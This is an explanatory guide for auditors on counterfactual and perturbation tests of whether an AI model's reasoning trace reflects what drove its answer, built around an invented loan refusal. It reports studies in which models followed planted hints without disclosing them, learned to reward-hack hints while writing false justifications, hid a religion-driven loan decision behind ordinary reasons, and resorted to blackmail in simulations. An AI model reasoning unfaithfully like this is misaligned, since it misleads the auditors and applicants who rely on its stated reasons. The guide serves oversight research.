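# Testing whether an AI's reasoning trace reflects what drove its answer: counterfactual and perturbation tests for auditors

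## What a reasoning trace is and what an auditor can ask of it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers a question. All of this text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. When a model helps decide on a loan, a job or a university place, the trace looks like a ready-made statement of reasons, and an auditor checking the decision will want to know whether to rely on it.

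Reasoning traces began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples or a request to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason this way without being asked, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts. Strictly, only the raw text of this reasoning is a trace, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish it, so outsiders often see only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can leave out the original's hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

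### How the model gets from a question to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model processes the whole text again to compute probabilities for the next one. Once the trace ends, the same procedure produces the answer.

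*Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) represents the output that contains the answer as f(x, h, ε), where x is the prompt, h is the trace and ε is the random seed that fixes the draws. The formula includes x as well as h because the model still has access to the whole prompt when it writes its answer, and nothing forces that answer to depend on the trace.

Repeat runs differ because the seed ε differs. One early draw can change the course of the trace, since every later token builds on it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore treat a reasoning model as a distribution over possible traces, of which any single run is one sample. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, screen résumés 100 times per prompt and selected eight prompts on which its verdict varied. On those eight, it recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. The same résumé can therefore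 get either verdict, but because they selected the prompts for their variability, the figure doesn't show how often verdicts vary in general.

### An invented loan refusal

In an invented example, a lender's model reads a loan application, writes a trace and refuses the loan. The trace cites a debt-to-income ratio (the share of the applicant's income that goes on debt payments) of 43%, against the lender's guideline of 40%, as well as eight months in the current job and small savings. The application also lists the applicant as treasurer of a religious association, which the trace never mentions. An auditor must decide whether the trace accounts for the refusal.

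The reasons in the trace are all ordinary lending reasons, so it looks unobjectionable. But it could read exactly the same if the line about the association had changed the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications designed to differ in a single attribute. In one pair the only difference was a sentence about religious affiliation, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Neither trace cited religion. The model justified the rejection by calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and justified the approval by saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

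The direction of that effect is a reason to be cautious about reading the invented refusal as obvious prejudice. An average over thousands of applications also does not establish what drove the decision on any one of them.

### Why a convincing trace need not be faithful

A reasoning trace is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes from earlier work on explanations. An unfaithful trace can still be fluent, relevant and even correct. Lanham and colleagues also caution that although the model writes the trace before the answer, the trace may not have caused the answer.

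Training is one reason a trace can fail to reflect what produced the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two kinds of automatic reward used to train *DeepSeek-R1-Zero*, an early open reasoning model: one for a correct answer and one for putting the trace in the right format. Neither reward depends on whether the trace reports what produced the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces.

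Another reason is that the networks process many things in parallel, while prose presents one step at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table (a number near 36 plus a number near 60) with separate calculation features. When asked how it got the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it isn't a reasoning trace, but auditors worry about the same kind of mismatch in traces.

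A trace can contain a valid derivation and still omit what drove the answer, so an auditor cannot establish its faithfulness by checking that the reasoning is sound. *Correct but Incomplete* (Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, 2026) inserted the right answer into prompts as a user's guess and collected 180 cases in which this turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 90% to 100% of those cases, depending on the model, the trace did not acknowledge the guess. Between 36% and 59% of the traces that omitted it still contained a valid derivation. The six models were small, and the experiment shows that such traces exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

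Soundness alone is hard to judge. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three AI judges a set of computer-security analyses, along with the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The panel labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

### Three questions and two arrows

"Does the trace account for this refusal?" is really several questions, and different tests answer them:

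- Did the written text carry the decision, or would the model have refused without it?
- Did the reasons in the text (the ratio, the short employment, the savings) matter to the decision?
- Did the text leave out something that mattered, such as the association?

A trace can be accurate without contributing to the answer. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that on an easy question, the trace and the answer may both report what the model had already worked out while processing the prompt. A trace can also include reasons that have little effect on what the model does. Macar and colleagues studied simulated scenarios in which models resort to blackmail and found that sentences about self-preservation in the traces had a negligible effect on whether blackmail followed.

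Each of the questions asks for a counterfactual: what would have happened in this same case had one thing been different. No log file contains that. The auditor has to approximate it with an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or the trace, made to see whether the answer changes. A small diagram helps to keep track of what each intervention can reveal. Influence can reach the answer by two routes:

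> facts → trace → answer
>
> facts → answer

In the invented case, the facts are the contents of the application and the answer is the refusal. The tests interfere with the arrows in different places.

| What the auditor does | Effect on the arrows | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the trace and asks for the decision at once | Cuts trace → answer | Whether the text carried the decision |
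| Shortens, corrupts or rewords the trace | Cuts facts → trace for the altered passage | Whether the text carried the decision |
| Regenerates the trace from a chosen point | Cuts neither; draws a new continuation | Whether a particular step steered the decision |
| Changes a fact that the trace cites | Cuts neither; the change travels along both routes | Whether the cited reasons mattered |
| Adds or removes a fact that the trace does not mention | Cuts neither; the change travels along both routes | Whether the trace left out something that mattered |
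| Places a trace written for one version of the facts after another version | Cuts facts → answer for the fact that differs | Which route an influence took |

The last row of the table has a precise form. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, borrow it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect between a direct path and a path through some intermediate variable. Applied to the invented case, let p(x, c) be the probability of refusal when the model processes application x followed by trace c. Write x₁ for the application with the line about the association and x₀ for the application without it, and c₁ and c₀ for the traces the model writes in response to each. Then:

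> direct effect = p(x₁, c₀) − p(x₀, c₀)
>
> indirect effect = p(x₀, c₁) − p(x₀, c₀)

To measure the direct effect, the auditor adds the line to the application while holding the trace fixed. To measure the indirect effect, the auditor leaves the line out but uses the trace the model wrote with the line present. Zaman and Srivastava averaged both effects over many multiple-choice questions, using a hint about the answer in place of the association. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models they first tested, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

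So a factor can be absent from the text and still influence the answer by shaping the text. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In their experiments, a hint affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Suppose the association led the model to dwell on the 43% when it would otherwise have discounted it. If an auditor deleted the trace, the refusal might reverse. That would show that the decision depended on the text, but the text would still omit the association that shaped it.

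Both main families of test date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues altered the input, for example by arranging the options so that the correct one was always in the same position, and found that the traces never mentioned the pattern that influenced the answers. The hint tests developed from this work. Lanham and colleagues altered the trace itself by truncating it, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. They meant each test to rule out one way in which a trace might be unfaithful, and presented no single test as conclusive.

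### The dispute over what traces explain

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is not sufficient to explain a model's behaviour without further verification. They hold that this verification must be causal, which means changing the steps or the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. They value traces as a means of communication but object to over-reliance on them. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought also treated it as a way of interpreting the model, and among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

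Their standard for faithfulness is demanding. The reasoning must be procedurally sound, meaning that it follows the proper rules of the task. Its statements must be causally relevant, so that reversing one would change the answer. It must also be complete, disclosing every relevant cause, though not every internal computation. A trace whose steps affect the answer can still fail if it omits another influence. Lanham and colleagues use a narrower definition that doesn't require soundness, and it is better suited to auditing. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's religion and its trace stated this, the reasoning would be indefensible, but the trace would be faithful and the auditor would know why the loan was refused.

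Completeness is the most disputed requirement. Zaman and Srivastava, replying to Barez and colleagues, argue that any prose account of a computation spread across a network must compress it, and that an omission may only mean the account is incomplete. To support this, they sampled many traces for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention a professor's hint was close to 90%. For the other two small models it stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or formatting. Their argument is fair as a claim about what models can report, but it is less useful to an auditor, who has to assess the one trace that accompanied the refusal.

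Researchers disagree even about what traces are. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls them "mumblings", words that may help a model retrieve an answer without describing how it did so. His laboratory replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind a celebrated mathematical proof "is reasoning like a human would".

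*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more practical position. It treats the trace as a scratchpad for work that the model cannot do in one pass, and tests whether the trace is informative enough to catch behaviour of interest. The researchers gave models maths problems beyond their ability, along with clues to the answers. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complicated to use without a trace, they found three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. An automatic detector, given the problem, the trace and the output but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used the clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those in which it had not.

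These are strong results for hard problems, but they bear least on cases like the invented refusal. A model needs no scratchpad to compare 43% with 40% or to register that an applicant belongs to a religious association. METR's detector did remain accurate on easy clues, which traces often failed to acknowledge. But the models in those tests could not solve the underlying problem, so when they took an answer from the clue, the trace was likely to lack a derivation. A trace for the refusal can give a complete justification, because the 43% ratio exceeds the 40% guide whether or not the association played any part.

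## Records, access and repeat runs needed before testing

Every test of the hypothetical refusal compares new runs with the original decision, so the auditor first has to recreate that decision using the same model, text and settings. The auditor can't do this if the lender kept only the application, the trace and the verdict.

### What the log must contain

The model name in a request often doesn't identify the exact model that answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. In the bug report *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer requested `gpt-5.2` and got a response labelled `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The lender should store both the name it sends and the name it gets back. Even that may not be enough, because providers can replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. OpenAI provides a `system_fingerprint`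 field to help customers notice such changes.

Once a provider retires a model, its customers can no longer do any test that needs a new run. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Amazon's cloud service may withdraw that model as early as 8 September 2027, a year after launch. A complaint about a loan could arrive later than that. The auditor could still read the trace and look for patterns across other logged decisions, but tests on a successor model would only show how the successor behaves. Lenders can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, and keeping a copy of the files.

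The prompt includes everything the model processed: the lender's standing instructions, the application, the results of any tools and any documents the software retrieved. In the invented case, the 40% guideline comes from a policy document that the software fetches for each application. If the lender has since raised the guideline to 45%, a rerun with today's document might well approve the loan, and the auditor could mistake the policy change for the effect of whatever they were testing.

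Sampling settings affect how often each answer comes up. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the more probable tokens, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Top-p excludes the least probable tokens. The log should also include the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before answering. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the effort level becomes part of the prompt, so changing it changes the text the model processes. Defaults differ between models, so the lender should record the effort level even if it never chose one.

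If the service accepts a random seed, the seed fixes the random draws for an unaltered request. Replaying an altered request with the original random numbers also requires the random number generator's stored state at each token, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues explain in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024).

Finally, the log needs to include the raw trace. Without it, the auditor can still rerun the application, but each run produces a new trace, so the auditor can't test the one that accompanied the refusal.

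### Why identical requests can give different answers

Even with all of this on file, a rerun on a shared server may not match the original. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the mismatch to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can affect the total. A program that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts first.

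A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers, so other people's traffic can very slightly change a token's probability. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the software picks and, as a result, the rest of the text.

Identical requests can produce different completions even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 identical requests that produced 80 different completions. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 matched. In a speed test, that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

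Caching can also make repeat runs differ. Servers often store intermediate results for text they have recently processed and reuse them when a new request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Repeat runs matched in every token when reuse was off. When it was on, the output of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, differed from the uncached output in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. Each task took about ten requests, so a single loan decision would be affected less often. But the state of the cache is not part of the request, so even a complete log of the request is not enough to restore it.

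A seed solves neither problem because it controls only the random draws, a distinction that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also makes. Fully repeatable serving exists, but according to *LLM-42* (2026) it is used mostly for debugging and verification. An auditor should therefore expect variation and measure it. Even if exact repetition were available, it would only return the same refusal, without showing how close the decision had been.

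### What access each test needs

For some tests, the auditor only needs to send a prompt and receive an answer. Other tests need the model to continue from a partial trace that the auditor supplies, as though the model had written it. Token probabilities show how likely a refusal was as well as whether one occurred. An auditor with the weights can run the model privately and do all of this.

| Test | Least access needed | What more access adds |
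|---|---|---|
| Rerun the unchanged case | Plain queries | Weights allow control over batching and caching |
| Change a fact of the case | Plain queries | Continuation can separate the two routes to the answer |
| Plant a hint and check the trace for it | Plain queries and a readable trace | A raw trace removes doubt about the summary |
| Delete the trace and ask for the decision at once | Plain queries, if the service lets users switch reasoning off | Continuation allows an empty trace instead |
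| Shorten, corrupt or paraphrase the trace | Continuation from a supplied trace | Token probabilities reveal shifts too small to change the verdict |
| Regenerate the trace from a chosen point | Continuation from a supplied trace | Token probabilities show where the model was undecided |
| Keep the trace and redraw only the answer | Continuation from a supplied trace | Token probabilities can give the refusal rate without repeated draws |
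| Place a trace after a different version of the facts | Continuation from a supplied trace | Token probabilities make small effects measurable |
| Alter the model's internal activity | Weights | |

Pasting edited reasoning into an ordinary query needs less access than having the model continue from an edited trace. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, removing each step in turn, showing each step alone and shuffling the order. A trace with six steps takes 15 queries. However, the model may treat the pasted steps as part of the question and not as its own reasoning. If the user cannot switch reasoning off, the model can also write a new hidden trace before it answers, and the test then no longer controls the text that led to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty describe all ten of their main models as available only through providers' interfaces,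 but one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, has open weights and would have allowed the stronger continuation test.

### What the main providers allow at the end of 2026

Auditors can run few of these tests on the leading commercial models because the providers withhold raw traces. Customers can see at most a summary, and only if they request it. This applies to Anthropic's newest models and to OpenAI's, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, from 2025, directed customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to its sales team, so an auditor with a strong reason may as well ask the company. Asking the model itself is less likely to work, because several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer.

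Auditors also have limited control over the runs. Recent Claude models reject requests that set non-default values for temperature or top-p, or that end with a partly written reply for the model to continue. With GPT-6, users must remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from their requests whenever reasoning is on, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Users also cannot switch reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which rules out the simplest way of deleting the trace. Some smaller models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, let users switch it off.

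Anthropic and OpenAI can both return an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which a customer can send back in a later request but cannot read. They restrict its reuse to prevent distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, only the account that created the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it on the company's newest models. If an auditor sends the lender's copy from an unlinked account, the server drops the reasoning but still completes the request. The auditor could then believe they had tested the logged reasoning when the model never received it. OpenAI likewise removes stored reasoning when the organisation changes and, from GPT-6.2, when someone edits the earlier conversation.

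The auditor should therefore work through the lender's account and check the response for a list of dropped items, which both companies can provide. The lender also needs its own archive, because a complaint may arrive months later and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* specifies 30-day data retention.

Summaries are a poor replacement for the raw trace. Anthropic uses a different model to write them, and the model that made the decision never receives the summary. If an auditor deletes a sentence from a summary and pastes the rest into a new prompt, the test measures how the model responds to another model's prose. An unchanged answer would be weak evidence about the original reasoning.

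An omission from a summary is also ambiguous. If the summary of a loan decision leaves out the religious association, either the trace omitted it or the summariser did. A mention is stronger evidence of what the trace contained, because the summariser most likely took it from there. Tests that change the facts and compare verdicts avoid this problem, and they remain the best option for closed models.

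Open-weight models allow much more access. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host its open models can return the raw trace, which OpenAI's own hosted models don't return. In the invented case, the lender runs an open-weight model on its own servers and has logged everything listed above, so every test in the table is possible.

### Two baseline rates for the invented refusal

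The auditor first runs the model on the unchanged application 100 times, and the model writes a new trace each time. It refuses the loan in 80 runs, so its chance of approving the loan on the same facts is about one in five.

Next, the auditor supplies the logged trace and has the model redraw only the answer. This time it refuses in 97 of 100 runs. With p(x, c) again standing for the probability of refusal given application x and trace c, the two rates are related as follows:

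> P(refusal given x) = Σ P(c given x) × p(x, c), summed over every trace c the model might write

The 80% refusal rate estimates the left-hand side, an average over all possible traces, while the 97% rate estimates p(x, c) for the one trace in the log. Since the average is lower, some other traces must lead to refusal less often than the logged one. At least part of the randomness in this decision therefore came from which trace the model wrote.

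The 97% figure should not be taken as a score for faithfulness, because the application is still in the prompt and the model might refuse nearly as often after a different trace or none. The trace may also end with the verdict, which the model then only has to repeat. The auditor should check for this and, if the verdict is there, measure the rate again with the trace cut off just before the sentence that contains it.

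The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that Basu and Chakraborty also use, gives a 95% range of 71% to 87% for the rate in the fresh runs and 92% to 99% for the rate in the runs with the logged trace. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the top of the second range above 100%. The gap between the rates is 17 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 26, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

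At these rates, one rerun can't establish whether the line about the association affected the decision. Suppose the auditor deletes the line, reruns the application once and gets an approval. The deletion may not be the cause, because the unchanged application is also approved one time in five. A refusal wouldn't rule out an effect either. Even if deleting the line cut the refusal rate from 80% to 50%, half of all single reruns would still end in refusal. Two runs of the unchanged application give different decisions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

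### What to fix in advance

An auditor who tests enough factors will by chance find one that seems to matter. With 20 irrelevant factors and independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The auditor in the invented case lists four factors before starting (the three reasons in the trace and the association), which still leaves a 19% chance of a false alarm. Testing each factor at 1.25% would reduce the overall risk to 5% but require more runs.

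The number of runs needed depends on the smallest effect the auditor wants to detect. At the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 80 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 60%, and about 290 for a fall from 80% to 70%. With 100 runs of each version, the chance of detecting the smaller fall is only a little more than a third, so a null result cannot rule it out. The auditor should also set the number of runs before testing, because stopping as soon as a difference appears makes false alarms more likely. Each run needs a new seed. Alternating between the versions keeps a change in server load or software from affecting only one of them.

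The auditor must also decide what counts as a changed answer. The model might offer a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor or pass the application to a member of staff. Anyone who classifies these responses after seeing the results can bias the rate towards the result they expected. In the invented case, the auditor counts anything short of approval for the full amount as a refusal and ignores differences in wording. The auditor counts runs that end without a verdict separately, since one version of the application might cause more of them than another. If a judge model sorts the responses, the plan should also include its version and instructions.

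## Planting a hint and checking whether the trace mentions it

In the invented refusal, nobody knows whether the religious association influenced the decision, so the auditor can't tell whether the trace left out something that mattered. A hint test avoids this problem by adding a cue that points to a particular answer. The tester finds the runs in which the model switches to that answer and checks whether the model reports in its trace that it relied on the cue.

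The idea comes from experiments that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that reordering the options in those experiments changed up to 36% of answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, and many later hint tests follow their design.

### The procedure

On multiple-choice questions, the test runs as follows:

1. Ask the model each question without a cue and record its answer.
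2. Choose a different option as the target, add a cue that points to it, and ask again.
3. Keep only the runs in which the answer moves to the target.
4. Have a judge model read each of these traces and decide whether it reports relying on the cue.
5. Divide the number of traces that do by the number of runs kept. This gives the raw disclosure rate.
6. Correct that rate for answers that would have moved to the target anyway.

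Many testers plant only wrong answers, because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the question on its second attempt. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on a training method, adds two precautions. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and it uses open-ended questions so that the model is unlikely to give the planted answer by chance.

The last step matters because answers vary between repeat runs and can move to the target by chance. When that happens, the answer didn't depend on the cue, so counting a trace that omits the cue as a failure makes the disclosure rate too low. Chen and colleagues correct for this using p, the share of answers that move to the target; q, the share that move to some other option; and n, the number of options.

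> α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)
>
> corrected disclosure rate = raw disclosure rate / α, up to a maximum of 1

An answer that changes by chance to something other than the target can land on n − 2 options. If chance changes are equally likely to land on any option, q / (n − 2) of the answers reach the target by chance, and α is the share of switches that the cue caused.

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with four options each. With the cue present, 200 answers move to the target and 80 move elsewhere. Then p is 0.2, q is 0.08 and α is 1 − 0.08 / (2 × 0.2), or 0.8, so the cue caused about 160 of the 200 switches to the target. If 60 of those 200 traces mention relying on the cue, the raw disclosure rate is 30% and the corrected rate is 37.5%.

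However, chance switches are not always spread evenly. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without a hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answers, the model would have seemed to rely on it for those 16 questions without mentioning it. In the worked example, if 100 of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, the true rate would be 60%. METR dealt with this problem by using free-response maths questions that the model had failed ten times out of ten.

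A tester who can afford more runs can measure the chance rate directly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, do this with a score that Guan and colleagues introduced for monitorability, meaning how accurately a monitor can predict some chosen property of a model's behaviour. Let p₁ be the rate of the target answer with the cue and p₀ the rate without it:

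> R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁
>
> score = disclosure rate / R, up to a maximum of 1

R is the smallest share of target answers that the cue must have influenced. In the invented case, the model approves the unchanged application in 20 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 after the auditor adds a note in which a branch manager recommends approval. R is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or two thirds, so the note influenced at least 40 of the 60 approvals. If the model reports relying on the note in 30 of those 60 traces, the score is 0.5 / 0.67, or 75%.

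That 75% is an upper bound, because the note may also have influenced some of the approvals that could have happened without it. The calculation doesn't identify which 40 approvals the note influenced, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about sets of traces. A model could also score 100% by listing every fact in the file as influential. Guan and colleagues pair the score with a measure of false alarms, but Bürger and colleagues omit that measure because their experiments can't reliably establish that a factor had no influence.

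### Six types of hint and the 2025 results

Chen and colleagues used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reused them with more explicit wording on 12 open-weight models. The table gives Young's versions and their disclosure rates, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of hint | What the model receives | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A statement that the model chose the target in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
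| Sycophancy | A statement that a Stanford professor in the subject favours the target | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Machine-readable tags that give the target as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | A statement that the automatic grader expects the target | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | A statement that the target comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The options in a new order, with the target first | Not scored |

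Chen and colleagues found much lower rates in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's summary of their paper. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

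Reinforcement learning on hard maths and coding problems raised Claude's disclosure rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they disclosed using the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers in their traces.

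These figures come from models that their developers replaced long ago. Anthropic also cautioned that the questions were too easy to require a trace, and that real tasks differ from multiple-choice quizzes.

### Results from 2026

Young put 498 questions to each model, once without a hint and once with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The text hints moved 10,276 answers to the hinted answer, and 69.7% of those traces disclosed the hint. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. Young did not correct for answers that switched by chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

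The type of hint mattered nearly as much as the model. Models were least likely to mention hints that applied social pressure, though Young had expected metadata and grader hints to go unreported most often. Young suggests, but did not test, that safety training may make models more likely to discuss stolen answers or a rigged grader than deference to an expert.

The disclosure rate also depends on whether the tester checks the trace or the final answer. A rough keyword count found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a lender has kept only the explanation at the end of the model's output, a high disclosure rate for the trace gives the auditor little information about that explanation.

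Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models and reports a much lower figure of 20.7%. That figure covers every trial with a hint and an ordinary prompt, including those in which the hint had no effect on the answer, so it isn't a disclosure rate in the sense used here. Mehta also counted acknowledgments by searching for phrases as general as "note that", which can appear in a trace for other reasons.

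Mehta found that telling models someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they acknowledged hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised acknowledgment to 100%, but in a control test without hints, 68.2% of responses still reported one. The instruction also cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models follow hints more often. An auditor who adds such an instruction is therefore testing a system that behaves differently from the one that made the decision.

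When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta takes this to mean that they had noticed it and chosen not to report it. But the question is leading, and a model can find the hint when it processes the conversation again, so a yes is weak evidence about what happened during the first response.

A 2026 replication found that all thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the ones Chen and colleagues had tested. These results contradict Anthropic's claim, reported by 2025, that its newer models used hints too rarely for this kind of test to work.

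All thirty also disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from models solving the question on a second attempt. Dropping every question that a model solved unaided in any of five extra runs reduced the median gap to 19 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. Tests that plant only wrong answers measure influence more cleanly, but they probably overstate how often a model discloses a cue that agrees with a defensible answer. The invented refusal is closer to that kind of cue, since the 43% ratio already supports refusing the loan.

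For many of the newest models, including all the GPT and Gemini models, the replication tested only summaries of the reasoning, so their scores are not comparable with those of models that expose the raw trace.

### Different judges, different rates

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for disclosure and a possible update to the model all contributed to the higher rate. The thirty-model replication also failed to reproduce the original figures. R1 followed wrong hints far less often in its runs, and the disclosure rate was far higher with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, judged the same traces, the rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure.

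In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young tested how the choice of judge affects the disclosure rate by applying three methods to the same 10,276 traces. A search for 38 text patterns gave a rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three judge models also reviewed the traces that matched no pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

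The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, where the combined method classified 97.3% of traces as disclosing the hint and Sonnet classified 53.9% that way. Only the combined method counted the trace as disclosing in 883 of those cases, and only Sonnet did in two. Most of the disputed traces mentioned the professor, and the disagreement was over whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changed the model rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet, which seems inconsistent with the statement in *Lie to Me* that relative rankings were stable.

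Some traces are hard for anyone to classify. In one from the replication, R1's reasoning about a medical question repeatedly favours one option. The trace notes that a leaked grader expects another option and states that R1 shouldn't rely on this, but R1 then gives the grader's answer. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the trace as disclosing the hint, but Claude 3 Opus did not.

Young had no human labels to show which method was right. Results vary widely when researchers check judges by hand. Bürger and colleagues compared their judge with 498 of their own labels and found 93% to 95% agreement. Zaman and Srivastava found 80% agreement, but their judge identified only 31% of the traces that disclosed a hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually disclosed one. Agreement can still be high because few of the traces disclosed a hint, so the judge could be right most of the time by answering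 no.

Missed disclosures and false flags can largely cancel out in an average. If 100 traces disclose the hint, a judge with those error rates flags 31 of them and about 55 others, or 86 in total. The measured disclosure rate would be only slightly too low, but nearly two thirds of the flags would be wrong. An auditor who wants a verdict on a single trace should both run a judge on it and read it.

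### Does silence mean the trace is unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava's objection that an omission may only make a trace incomplete rests partly on repeated sampling, which they measure with a score called faithful@k: the chance that at least one of k traces discloses the hint. For each question they drew 128 samples and kept the n whose answer had switched to the hinted one. If c of those disclosed the hint, then:

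> faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The nearly 90% given earlier is the best model's score at k = 16, but a model can score high even if few of its traces disclose the hint. If 10 of 100 traces disclose it, faithful@16 is 84%, although any single trace has a 90% chance of omitting it.

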